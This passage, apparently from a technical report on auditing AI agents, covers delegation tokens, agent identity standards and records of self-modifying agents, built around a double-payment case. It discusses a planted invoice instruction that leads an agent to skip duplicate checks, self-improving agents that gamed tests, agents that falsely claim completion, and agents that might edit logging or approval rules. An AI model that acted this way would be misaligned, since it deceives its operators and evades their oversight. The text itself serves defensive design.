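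The instance needs its own entry because many copies of one agent can run at once. If the optimising agent ran twenty times that night for different managers, its name and version would be the same in all twenty runs. A draft that Sharif submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, defines an agent identity as a cryptographic credential for one specific instance. It defines the principal separately, as the person, organisation or service the agent acts for.

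Vispute and Kadam include most of these facts in the sample record for their database agent. The record lists the agent's version, the on-call team that delegated the task, the access policy behind the delegation, and a single permission, to read monitoring data. The authority chain runs from an automatic incident trigger through the team to the agent, and doesn't identify any individual. To find someone to question, an investigator would also need the on-call rota for that day.

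OpenTelemetry's agent attributes record an agent's identifier, name and version but not who authorised it to act, as TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, points out in a commentary. OpenTelemetry's conventions also have no attribute for whether policy permitted a tool call or whether a person approved a specific action. TinyFish considers the conventions useful for their original purpose of helping developers find bugs. A company can add its own attributes for who authorised an agent and what it was permitted to do, but other companies' tools won't recognise them.

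### Subjects and actors in OAuth tokens

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets software use an online service on someone's behalf without their password. An authorisation server issues an access token, which the software presents with each request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how software can exchange one token for another, for example to call a further service.

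An agent can act for someone else, such as a manager, by impersonation or delegation. In impersonation, the agent's token names only the manager, so the service that receives it can't tell the agent from the manager. In delegation, the token names the manager as the subject and the agent as the actor, so the agent keeps its own identity.

A developer can cause impersonation by accident. An exchange request must include a token for the subject, but the token for the actor is optional, and delegation is impossible without it. A harness that sends only the required fields will therefore get a token that names only the manager, and the settings service will log the manager as the user.

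### Where reading became editing

Suppose the manager lets the optimising agent read the company's settings, and the agent passes part of the task to a sub-agent that handles settings. The authorisation server issues a token at each step:

| | Manager to optimising agent | Optimising agent to settings agent |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Manager | Manager |
| Current actor | Optimising agent | Settings agent |
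| Prior actor | None | Optimising agent |
| Scope (what the token permits) | Read settings | **Edit settings** |

The permission to read became a permission to edit when the authorisation server issued the settings agent's token. In this version of the case, the server allowed this because its policy lets the settings agent edit settings, whoever the subject is. The manager never granted that right, so the company should question whoever wrote the policy.

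The settings agent's token would contain these fields, among others:

```
"sub": "manager",
"scope": "settings:edit",
"act": {
  "sub": "settings-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "optimising-agent" }
}
```

The outer "act" names the current actor, and the nested one names the prior actor. These entries contain only identities, so this token doesn't show that the optimising agent had read-only permission. Someone who examined the token after the double payment would find an unbroken chain from the manager to the edit and might conclude that the manager had authorised the edit.

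To detect the change, the company has to log each exchange at the authorisation server, with the scopes of both tokens. A program can then flag every exchange where the new token has a scope the old one lacked. RFC 8693 doesn't forbid such exchanges, and some will be harmless, because each service defines its own scopes and two services may use different names for the same right. The log should identify the tokens without storing usable copies, since a thief could use a copy until it expired.

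Three other rules in RFC 8693 affect what the chain is good for:

- A service that receives a token must base its access decision on the token's main fields and the current actor. Prior actors are "informational only". The settings service therefore can't use the nested entry to refuse edits that began with the optimising agent.
- A token can name a party that may act for its subject, in a field called "may_act". The manager's token could name the optimising agent there, and the authorisation server could then turn away other agents. The field says who may act, but it doesn't limit what they may do.
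- An exchange creates no lasting tie between the old token and the new one. If the company cancels the manager's token, the settings agent's token may keep working until it expires. Jones and colleagues' own example lasts one minute, which limits the damage.

### Agent identifiers and authenticated delegation

OAuth tokens work between systems that have agreed to trust an authorisation server, but a supplier that receives a message from an unknown agent has no such agreement. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving identifiers to instances of AI systems, such as a single chat session, and letting people who deal with an instance look up information about it. It compares these to aircraft identifiers, which pick out a particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about others of its type. An investigator could use an instance's identifier to find out whom to question,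 and the supplier could use it to find out whom to ask to shut down a malfunctioning agent.

Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most warranted where a system can have a large effect on the world, such as in financial transactions. But an agent's operator can leave the identifier out, so the scheme depends on others having a reason to require one, as a bank might before accepting a payment instruction.

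*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) focuses on the link between an agent and its user. It extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, with three credentials. One identifies the user, one identifies the agent, and a delegation token ties the two together and states what the agent may do. A service can then check both the agent's identity and what the user authorized.

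They also propose translating permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that software can enforce and people can audit. This would work well for "you may look at the settings but not change them", but badly for "cut the backlog", which states a goal without saying which means are permitted. Any rule the software derived from that instruction would go beyond what the manager said, so the manager should confirm the rule before it takes effect.

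### How attribution gets lost

Most of these designs assume that each agent has its own credentials. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that in practice agents often share or borrow credentials, which makes it impossible to tell what acted, for whom and with what authority.

If the optimising agent, the approving agent and a nightly backup program all use one service account, the log shows the same account name for everything they do. An investigator then has to tell their actions apart by timing and network address, which may fail if they run on the same machine. Long-lived access keys make this worse, because anyone who has ever copied a key could still be using it.

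When an agent uses **an employee's login**, the log attributes its actions to a real person, which is more misleading than attributing them to a service account. The agent also gets all of that person's permissions. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, rejected this arrangement at a conference in October 2026. "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles," he said, as reported in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*. Agents that run on an employee's computer often work this way by default, since the operating system treats their actions as the employee's.

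**Inherited tokens.** Suppose the optimising agent starts three sub-agents, one to read the queue, one to search the policies and one to edit settings, and gives each a copy of its own token. The log then shows all three as the same actor, and the sub-agent that searches policies can also edit settings, which its task doesn't require. Giving each sub-agent a separate token, limited to the permissions its task needs, would fix both problems.

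Some services log only the last caller. The bank's log records the company's payment service, and the payment service's log records the harness. Both entries are correct, but the approving agent doesn't appear in the bank's log. RFC 8693 lets a token carry the earlier actors, but that information is lost if the service discards the token and keeps only its caller's name. The company should store the whole chain of actors and the trace identifier with each payment.

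Human approval doesn't necessarily restore the link. According to *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, an article in the Japanese technology outlet @IT, NIST has warned that people who receive frequent approval requests may start to accept them by reflex, which weakens accountability. The record would then show that the manager clicked "approve" on a limit change, even though the manager never read it. NIST points to an alternative in which someone approves a "flight plan" beforehand and software stops the agent if it departs from the plan. The optimising agent's plan might let it read the queue and propose new limits, but the software would block any attempt to set one.

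### NIST's project and the internet drafts in late 2026

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence runs a project on agent identity. The project began in February 2026 with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues), which drew more than 600 responses. In August, Fisher argued on NIST's blog that agents need a strong identity foundation (*Back to the Future*, 2026). NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and entitlements, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. In September, NIST finalised separate guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026).

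*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October with ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, an agent should have an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for, and others should be able to trace it back to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Its permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to try, and its actions should go into a tamper-evident record that it can't alter. In the invoice case, these principles would rule out the shared service account, the manager's login and a standing right to edit payment limits.

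The principles are a starting blueprint and don't bind anyone. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet all of them. It plans demonstrations for companies and consumers and, at the end, a detailed practice guide. Meanwhile, the centre is publishing resources and reviewing comments on a rolling basis, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies have had to use for AI since an executive order in September 2026.)

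The IETF drafts are at an earlier stage. RFC 8693 allows a chain of actors but doesn't specify how successive systems should build, preserve or check that chain. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) similarly criticises inconsistency across several kinds of token. This version of the draft expired on 1 November 2026.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes more detailed rules. Each workflow keeps one identifier across exchanges, and an actor joins the chain only when it acts towards a later service, not when it merely receives a token. In the simpler version, everyone trusts the authorisation server to report the chain accurately. In the stronger version, each actor also signs its own step, and a running code links each step to the earlier ones, much like a hash chain. An auditor could then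 check the settings agent's participation without relying only on the server, if someone has kept the signed proofs.

The draft doesn't fully cover branching. If the optimising agent starts three sub-agents, each gets a separate chain, and the investigator has to assemble the tree from them. People at companies including Oracle and JPMorgan Chase wrote the draft, which suggests some commercial interest, but it is an individual proposal that expires on 17 December 2026 unless they renew it. A company that needs delegation chains today has to choose its own conventions and document them.

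### The author of an instruction

Even a perfect delegation chain shows only whose authority an agent used, and the instruction may have come from someone else. Suppose a supplier's invoice contains a line saying that its invoices need no duplicate check, and the approving agent obeys it. The token correctly names the company as principal and the agent as actor, but it doesn't record that the instruction came from the supplier. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

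Conventional software keeps commands separate from data, so a payment program won't execute a sentence it finds in an invoice. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey of agent security, Mostafavi (2026) explains that this boundary breaks down in agents because natural language serves as data, control logic and the means of communication between components. No one can count on a model to ignore every instruction it comes across in untrusted text. But models do ignore many of them, so Mostafavi overstates the case by equating any untrusted text an agent retrieves with executable code.

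Prasad and colleagues warn that disclosing the actor chain doesn't prevent abuse through the content of a request, and they treat the safety of that content as out of scope. For example, the optimising agent might send a sub-agent the message "set the limit to €20,000, as policy allows". Every signature would be valid even if an outsider had planted that policy in the archive.

The origin of an instruction also affects how a company classifies an incident. In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's controls. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines an uninstructed action as one that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take. An action caused by planted text therefore counts as instructed. The practices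 mainly address training and evaluating agents, but they can also apply to companies that use agents.

By this definition, if the agent raised the limit because of text an outsider planted, that would be an instructed action. If the memo was a genuine old policy that the agent wrongly treated as permission, no adversary was involved, and whether the action was instructed depends on whether "cut the backlog" directed the agent to change payment controls. The company can't decide whether the action was instructed without knowing who wrote the text the agent read.

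### Labelling the context by origin

The harness assembles the agent's context, so it can record where each part came from. For the optimising agent, it could label the system prompt as the developers' text, "cut the backlog" as the manager's, and the memo as a document from the archive. Each label should also record whether that source may give the agent instructions. Naming the archive is not enough for the memo, because its author, its last editor and the person who filed it may be different people. The memo's label should also point to the document's history.

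Labels can also get lost between steps. If the agent summarises the memo in its notes and reads them later, a poorly designed harness will label the text as the agent's own. The same happens when one agent sends the memo's content to another. The harness has to keep the original label with the text.

The harder problem begins once the model has processed everything together. Any part of the context may have influenced any part of the output, so the only safe label for an output y is the combined origins of all n pieces of context, c₁ to cₙ:

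O(y) = O(c₁) ∪ O(c₂) ∪ … ∪ O(cₙ).

For the new limit, this gives a list containing the developers, the manager and the memo's author. The list shows who could have influenced the change but not who did. As the agent reads more and feeds its own outputs back into its context, the list grows until it includes nearly every origin for nearly every action. A rule that blocked any limit change with an unauthorised origin would then block almost all limit changes, including good ones.

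A company can avoid some of this mixing by using two models. One reads the untrusted documents and has no access to tools. The other can act but receives only values in a fixed format, such as an amount and an expiry date. The format keeps planted instructions from reaching the second model as text, but a false amount can still get through, so the company has to check important values against a source it trusts. The arrangement also makes the agent less flexible, because someone has to decide beforehand which values matter.

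Rerunning the decision without the memo can estimate how much the memo influenced it, but not whether the memo gave an instruction. The sentence "The limit used to be €20,000" contains no command but might lead the agent to the same number, and its author would have no reason to expect that.

### Privacy and pseudonyms

A full delegation chain reveals the principal to every service that receives it. If the optimising agent checks a supplier's credit rating under the manager's name, the rating agency learns which manager is examining which supplier. Agents can make thousands of such requests, so the services' logs could reveal a lot about someone's work or, for a personal assistant, their health and politics. A permanent identifier for the agent has a similar effect even if the principal isn't named, because services can match it across their logs.

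Pseudonyms reduce this exposure. Jones and colleagues advise putting as little data as necessary into a token, which may mean representing the user by a pseudonym. The authorisation server could give the rating agency and the bank different random identifiers for the manager, so the two can't match their records by identifier. Prasad and colleagues let a company hide some or all of the earlier actors from the recipient, and suggest showing only the current actor when a bank processes wire payments. But a service can't refuse a request because of an earlier actor it can't see.

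For accountability, somebody has to keep the table that connects pseudonyms to names and disclose an entry on a lawful request, such as a court order. Car number plates work similarly, since any witness can write one down but only an authority with access to the register can find the owner. The table has to last as long as the logs that depend on it. A court may have little power over a holder in another country. If the company holds the table, it could delete the entry that incriminates it. An outside holder avoids that conflict of interest, but it would know who is behind every agent, and a single leak would reveal all of those identities.

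The objection is weaker inside the company, where the manager gave the instruction as part of the job and the company can restrict access to the log. The bank usually needs to know only that the company authorised the payment, so the company can keep the manager's name in its own records.

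## Recording changes a system makes to its own workflow

The company needs a record of the workflow update as well as the delegation chain. The chain can show that the optimising agent had permission to edit payment settings, but not what the edit replaced, whether anyone tested it, or which later payments went through because of it.

### What an agent can change

*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) groups self-changing agents by whether they change their model, memory, tools or workflow. An investigator needs finer categories, because a "version" of a payment limit is different in kind from a version of a model. The table runs roughly from the easiest changes to trace to the hardest, although memory causes more problems than its position suggests. Here, a skill is a written procedure that an agent stores and reuses, and weights are the numbers a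 model learns in training.

| What changes | What counts as a version | How to compare two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | All the values at one time | Value by value |
| Prompts | The exact text | Line by line, then by running both on the same cases |
| Stored memory | Everything in the store at one time | Entries added, edited or deleted |
| Reusable skills | A numbered file with a link to its predecessor | Line by line, then by running both on the same tasks |
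| Tools | The description, the input format and the code behind them | Side by side, then with identical test calls |
| Order of steps | A diagram of the steps and the conditions between them | Steps added, removed or rerouted |
| Code | A commit, which is a saved state of all the files | Line by line, then with tests |
| Model weights | The file of parameters, identified by its hash | By behaviour on test cases |

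When a setting changes, a reader can learn almost everything about the change by comparing the old and new values. Anyone can work out how the effect of a €20,000 limit differs from that of a €5,000 limit. But when two prompts differ by three words, nobody can tell from the words alone whether the agent will behave differently, so the company has to run both.

Tools and steps can change without leaving two versions to compare. Another company that runs a tool can rewrite the code without changing the description. If the agent chooses its next step as it goes, there is no workflow diagram, so an investigator has to compare traces of actual runs.

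A hash shows only that two sets of weights differ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises against letting production agents change their own weights, because an agent could, in principle, alter its own objectives this way. Some scientific workflows do retrain their model on the data they produce. Alnasir writes that restoring one of these may require a single consistent snapshot of the simulation, the weights, the state of the training process, the history of data selection and the state of the workflow. Restoring the workflow and the weights from different days would produce a combination that never ran.

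### Memory changes without a release

A company usually releases a new prompt or new code on purpose, at a known time, but an agent writes to its memory during ordinary work. Suppose the approving agent handles a corrected invoice and stores the note "this supplier sends corrections under the same number". A month later it reads the note, mistakes a duplicate for a correction and pays it. The model, prompt, code and settings are the same as before, so a list of releases would show no change.

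*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how a stale summary can turn into a project rule. Similarly, the supplier note began as a description of one case, and the agent later used it as a procedure. *SKILL.nb* (2026) warns that many self-improving agents add lessons to memory without strict checks, so a single wrong entry can silently corrupt later behaviour.

Checking entries when the agent writes them helps, but it would not have caught the note about corrections if the note was true then. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) calls this problem "audit debt". Each time an agent reuses a stored item, it relies on a check made under earlier conditions, and most systems never repeat it.

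*EvoAgent* (2026) describes an agent framework that applies different rules to different kinds of stored information. The framework updates a user's profile directly only from what the user explicitly says. If it infers something from several conversations, it shows the user a suggestion and waits for confirmation. Agents can't write skills directly. A company could adopt a similar rule for its approving agent, letting it store facts about a case freely but requiring a person's approval for any entry about how to treat future cases. The two kinds of entry are hard to separate, as the supplier note shows, so facts should also have an expiry date.

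The company should log every write with the run that made it, and each decision record should list the entries the agent retrieved. Deleting a bad entry leaves behind any content the agent has copied from it into a summary or a skill. To find those copies, the company needs links from each entry to whatever the agent derived from it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* treats such provenance, and the ability to withdraw an entry, as requirements rather than existing capabilities.

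### The change record

*Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) recommends treating each lasting self-made change as a patch, a separate edit with its own origin, scope and way back, instead of letting it disappear into the agent. For the change of limit, a full record would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Before and after | Automatic payment limit: €5,000 → €20,000, with the hash of each version of the payment rules |
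| Proposer | The optimising agent, with its version and the identifier of the run |
| Trigger | The manager's message, "cut the backlog" |
| Evidence relied on | The policy memo as retrieved, already expired |
| Tests run | None above €5,000 |
| Approver | None |
| Start time | 1 a.m., four days before the double payment |
| Means of reversal | Restore the €5,000 limit; recover any wrong payments from suppliers |

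The entries for tests, approver and evidence would each have given someone a reason to stop the change. A log line with just the new value and the time omits all three. The company can also have its software refuse any update whose record is incomplete. Later, the company may need the record to decide whether the update was a substantial modification under EU law.

"Means of reversal" needs two parts because restoring a setting doesn't undo what happened under it. Changing the limit back takes a second, while getting €14,000 back from a supplier may take weeks.

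EVOLUTION, a research tool described in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), keeps much of this information in the skill file. The top of each file lists the version, the parent version, the runs that prompted the revision and the status of its evaluation. Every later run also produces a trace linked to the version it used. An investigator can therefore look up the skill version used in a bad run, or find every run that used a given version.

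For the tests, *Agentic Artifact Creation* recommends a shadow system, which runs the changed workflow on unseen cases without affecting real work. The company could give the approving agent a year of old invoices between €5,000 and €20,000, including duplicates that people had caught, and see which ones it would have paid. If the agent misses one duplicate in ten, a test with 20 duplicates has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of exposing at least one miss. With only five duplicates, the chance falls to 41%.

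The choice of measure matters as much as the number of cases. The new limit reduced the backlog, as the manager wanted, by removing the checks that caused it. A limit of €1 million would have reduced it further, so the size of the backlog is not enough to judge whether a limit is a good one.

### Signed build records

Software companies have dealt with a related problem for years. A customer who installs a program can't tell from the file which source code it came from or whether someone altered it on the way. Version control solves part of this problem. Git, the most common system, records an author and a time for each commit and links the commits in a hash chain. But whoever makes the commit can enter any name as the author, and Git doesn't record how someone built the program from the source code.

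in-toto, an open framework, covers the steps in between. The project's owner signs a layout, which lists the expected steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step signs a record with the hashes of the files that went in and came out. A checking program then confirms that the right party signed each record and that the files leaving one step are the ones entering the next. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets standards for records of the build step. Its provenance record identifies the finished file by hash and names the build service, the source and the parameters. At the higher levels the build service has to sign the record, and the strictest level keeps the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps.

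Both carry over to agents fairly well. For the payment rules, the finished file is the version with the €20,000 limit, and the inputs are the previous version, the manager's message and the memo. If the layout requires a test and the finance director's signature, and the payment service rejects any rules without both, the agent's edit never takes effect. The signing key, like the log, belongs in a separate service out of the agent's reach.

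The comparison with software builds fails in two ways. A well-designed build produces the same file every time from the same inputs, so an outsider can repeat it and compare hashes, but an agent's output can vary from run to run. An agent's memory also has no release step at which someone could sign it. The company could add one by freezing the memory each night and signing the frozen copy, but then the agent couldn't use what it learned during the day until the next day.

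### Marking AI-written code

SLSA describes how a file was built, not who wrote its source code. The documentation for agentdiff, a tool that signs line-by-line records of AI authorship, uses this distinction to justify the tool, but the distinction is fair.

*Agent Trace* (2026), from the AI code editor company Cursor, proposes a shared format for recording who or what wrote code. Each record identifies a file and a range of lines, and can label those lines as written by a person, an AI model or both. It can also include the model's identifier, a link to the conversation that produced the code, and a hash for finding the lines if they move. To look up a line, a developer uses version control to find the revision that last changed it, then opens that revision's record and finds the range containing the line.

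The format is still a draft (version 0.1.0). It leaves open where to store the records and what to do when developers merge or rearrange their history and the line numbers no longer match. The model's identifier is optional, so a valid record may show only that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50. Cursor excludes code quality and legal ownership from the format's goals. In April 2026, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) rated the format worth assessing but reported only early interest from teams.

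The Linux kernel project tried a simpler method, asking contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and model version to any patch written with AI help. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* proposed replacing both names with "LLM" because the names gave vendors free advertising and added little useful information. On 8 October the maintainers agreed to drop the tag. According to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), about 10% of changes in the latest development cycle (1,884 of 18,533) carried the tag, while one maintainer guessed that 90% of contributors used AI. If both figures are roughly right, reviewers could infer almost nothing from a missing tag.

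Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, had objected on the project's mailing list that the tag was already useful for many patches in his part of the kernel. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* still requires the person who submits the code to review all of it and take responsibility for it, and forbids AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a contribution.

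The kernel project depends on thousands of outsiders to label their own work, and some left the label off for fear of a backlash. A company that runs its own agents doesn't have this problem, because the harness can write the label. The company also has more use for a record of the model version, because someone investigating a faulty update needs to find everything else that version wrote, while a kernel reviewer can judge a patch by reading it.

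### Finding the work that depends on a change

Once the company discovers the bad limit, it has to decide which payments to check. To do this, it needs a record that links a replaced rule or fact to every decision, task and completed piece of work that relied on it. Salas calls this record "change provenance".

Suppose the company processed 400 invoices between the change and the discovery. All 400 depend on the new limit in the provenance graph, since the harness consulted it each time. But an invoice under €5,000 would have gone through automatically under either limit, and one of €20,000 or more went to a person under either. If x is the amount, the change altered the route only where

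5,000 ≤ x < 20,000.

If 36 invoices fall in this range, only those 36 need review. The graph alone would have returned all 400, so the company needs the old and new values as well as the links.

This shortcut works because the limit is a fixed rule that anyone can reapply. If the optimising agent had instead reworded the approving agent's prompt, no formula could identify the affected invoices. The company would have to rerun all 400 with the old prompt, allowing for random variation, or have people check them.

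The 36 payments may also have affected later decisions, because each one went onto the list of recent payments that the approving agent reads when it handles later invoices. If a reviewer finds that one of the 36 was wrong, the company should follow the graph forward from that payment and check the decisions that relied on it, including those about invoices outside the range.

Salas tested this kind of tracing with MATRIX, a layer of ordinary software around a language model. MATRIX keeps a log that nobody can overwrite, records which version of each rule and fact a task relied on, and enforces the rules that its users declare. In the test, a model had completed six tasks for taking on a new vendor when a privacy rule changed. The change affected only the evidence required for one task, an agreement on data processing. MATRIX reissued that task and kept the other five results. The comparison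 system, which had no dependency records, repeated all six. Over three runs, MATRIX repeated 3 tasks and the comparison system repeated 18, and both ended up to date every time.

The saving was sixfold because the case was designed so that one task in six depended on the rule. If five in six had depended on it, the totals would have been 15 and 18. Salas told both systems about the amendment, so the test doesn't show that MATRIX would detect a change on its own. MATRIX can follow only the dependencies that someone declared. If one were missing, outdated work would stay in place and the record would show no problem, so repeating everything is safer when the dependencies are in doubt. Salas acknowledges that earlier systems could also rerun only the affected work.

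### Claims of completion and rules about completeness

A "tests passed" entry in a change record may be based only on the agent's own report. MATRIX treats an agent's statement that it has finished a task as a claim, and closes the task only when separate evidence meets a definition of completion written beforehand.

In Salas's completion study, the model claimed to have finished six tasks but had no valid evidence for the data-processing agreement. The comparison system used the same plan, which was correct. The model had reviewed that plan before starting but had not verified the work. The comparison system accepted the unsupported claim and closed the case in all three runs, while MATRIX kept it open in all three. In a second version, MATRIX asked for the missing evidence, received a countersigned agreement, checked it and closed the case, with the failed attempt still on file.

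These checks are only as reliable as their code. In a later test of a different part of the software, a programming fault caused MATRIX to wrongly close two of three deceptive runs. Salas has since fixed the fault.

The definitions can also be wrong, and MATRIX did badly here. Salas wrote a completeness rule listing the kinds of source a packet of documents must contain before the system may decide a case. On his own material, the rule stopped all 12 runs with missing sources and none of the 120 with complete ones. He then had AI agents assemble 30 new packets without seeing the rule, and had other AI agents judge whether they were complete. The judges found 23 incomplete and 7 complete, but the rule blocked all 30.

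A rule that rejected everything would have had the same result. After Salas adjusted how the system interpreted the packets, it still accepted only 3 of the 20 complete packets in another set. The reviewers weren't human experts, and 7 complete packets is a small sample, but no plausible error in their judgements would make the rule's results acceptable.

A company that refuses every update with an incomplete change record applies the same kind of rule. Before enforcing the rule, the company should test it on past updates from several departments and count how many good ones it would have blocked. If it would have blocked many, staff will probably start typing "n/a" in the required fields.

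### A system that rewrites its own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that edits its own program. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical system that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are out of reach in practice, so Zhang and colleagues used tests. Each round has four steps:

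1. A fixed program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring high scores and few existing offspring.
2. The parent's test logs go to a model, which proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child takes a coding test, and joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying models never changed, so the gains came from better tools and procedures, such as replacing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts and choosing the best. Newer models have since surpassed these scores, but the archive is still one of the clearest examples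 of a record of changes a system made to itself.

The archive connects each agent to its parent, its edits and its score. The best agent's line of descent includes two versions, at rounds 4 and 56, that scored worse than their parents. A company that kept only successful versions would be missing both and couldn't reconstruct how the final agent came about. Some of the drops may be noise, though, because most agents took at most 60 tasks, and a score near 50% on 60 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points either way.

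The lineage also revealed cheating that did not show in the scores, so a perfect score was a reason to examine the edit more closely. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a post by the company that co-developed the system, reports that some versions gamed a check instead of fixing the fault it was meant to measure, and that the researchers caught this by reading the recorded changes.

Later systems make versions harder to identify. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. A record of the version at the start of a run wouldn't identify the tools the agent used at the end. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) avoids this by freezing the skill library during each round, so that every run in the round uses a known version and revisions take effect in the next. After a warm-up period,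 its agents, which operate desktop programs, scored higher on average with the library than without it in every experiment, but differences at the start make it hard to attribute the whole gain to the skills.

*The Log is the Agent* (2026) proposes storing the agent's rules in the same log as its actions. The log then records each rule change as an event, so a developer can replay a run as it was before the change and see where the two versions diverge. The paper presents this as a possibility and doesn't test it on a self-improving agent.

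### Many small edits

Suppose the company lets the optimising agent change the payment limit by up to 10% without approval. The agent raises it by 10% whenever the queue grows, and after 15 edits the limit is about €20,900. Every edit has a complete change record and follows the rule.

Nobody can then name a single edit that let the duplicate through. Undoing any one of the 15 would leave the limit at about €19,000, so the €14,000 invoice would still skip human review. The company would have to undo five of them before the invoice went to review. By the formula Hu and colleagues use for causal contribution, each edit contributes 0, while the 15 together contribute 0.9.

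Real agents drift in this way without a numerical limit. In the experiments with desktop programs, agents working on the image editor GIMP kept revising a skill, and the system accepted each revision as an improvement on the one before. The repeated edits could still fail to recover the task that the skill came from.

The remedy is to compare each new version with the last one a person approved, as well as with the version just before it. The second edit, to €6,050, is 21% above the approved €5,000, so it needs approval. Changes to prompts and skills can't be measured as percentages, so the company has to keep a fixed set of test cases and run both the approved version and the current one on all of them, say once a month. This costs money and catches only the kinds of drift that the cases cover. Whoever approves changes also has to be willing to refuse them. If the finance director approves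 each new baseline because it is only slightly above the last, the drift continues at a slower pace.

### Edits to the logging or approval rule

An agent might also edit the rules that determine what the company logs or who has to approve a change. If it turns off logging for changes to limits, that edit may be the last one on file, and the log will look as though no limits changed afterward. If it removes the approval requirement, later changes will comply with the rules even if no one approved them.

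The usual response is to keep these rules where the agent can't write to them. *Agentic Artifact Creation* calls for independent authorisation of any change to permissions or to the criteria for judging an update, since a system can't demonstrate improvement by lowering its own standard. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose a design in which a written specification lists which tools each agent may use, where a person must give approval, and how far the agents may rearrange the workflow. For example, it can allow a coordinating agent to start up to three copies of a research agent. The component that manages the workflow can propose changes, but a separate program with fixed logic checks each one against the specification before it takes effect. Widening the specification requires approval from outside the workflow-managing component.

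Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype and ran it 50 times on each of three example specifications. A script that approved every request replaced the human reviewers, so the runs show that the software pauses for approval but not whether a reviewer would catch a bad request.

The arrangement has drawbacks. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points out that an agent can explore fewer solutions if it can't rewrite its own improvement procedure, and cites gains reported in several fields for newer systems that can. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept its archive and parent selection fixed, and EvoAgent fixes its whole improvement procedure, so both explore a narrower range than they could. For a company that pays invoices, this is probably a small loss. The greater drawback is staff time, because every change to a protected rule has to wait for a person.

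It is also hard to define which rules should be protected. The payment limit is an approval rule, because it determines which payments need a person's approval. But it also looks like an ordinary setting, and an optimising agent that couldn't change settings would be of little use. If the company had classified the limit as an approval rule, the agent could only have proposed changing it to €20,000, and the larger invoices would have kept accumulating until someone read the proposal.

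## Finding the step that caused a failure

Suppose the company has complete records of both runs in the invoice case. It still has to work out which step between "cut the backlog" and the second €14,000 payment caused the loss. Engineers call this task failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and the step that caused a run to fail. Doing this by hand is slow. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts each needed about half an hour for a run of about 33 steps. Researchers have therefore tried using models to do it.

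### The decisive error

Much of this research uses a definition that came with Who&When, a dataset of failed runs released in 2025. The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let Ω be 1 for a run that succeeds and 0 for one that fails. Let R(τ, t) be the run that results from replacing the action at step t of the recorded run τ with a correct one and letting everything after it happen again. For a failed run,

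t* = the smallest t for which Ω(R(τ, t)) = 1.

The agent that acted at step t* counts as the one at fault. This definition leaves out slips that made no difference, such as a misspelt supplier name in an agent's notes. It also leaves out later steps that only passed the error on.

### Who&When and three ways to read a log

Who&When contains 184 failed runs. Of these, 126 come from CaptainAgent, which assembles a team of agents for each task, and 58 from Magentic-One, whose team people designed by hand, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). The tasks involve searching the web, reading files and writing code. Human experts labelled the decisive step and the responsible agent in each run. The dataset's creators then tried three ways of having a model find them:

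- **All at once.** The model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to be the error.
- **By halving.** The model decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this with that half. A log of 32 steps takes five rounds.

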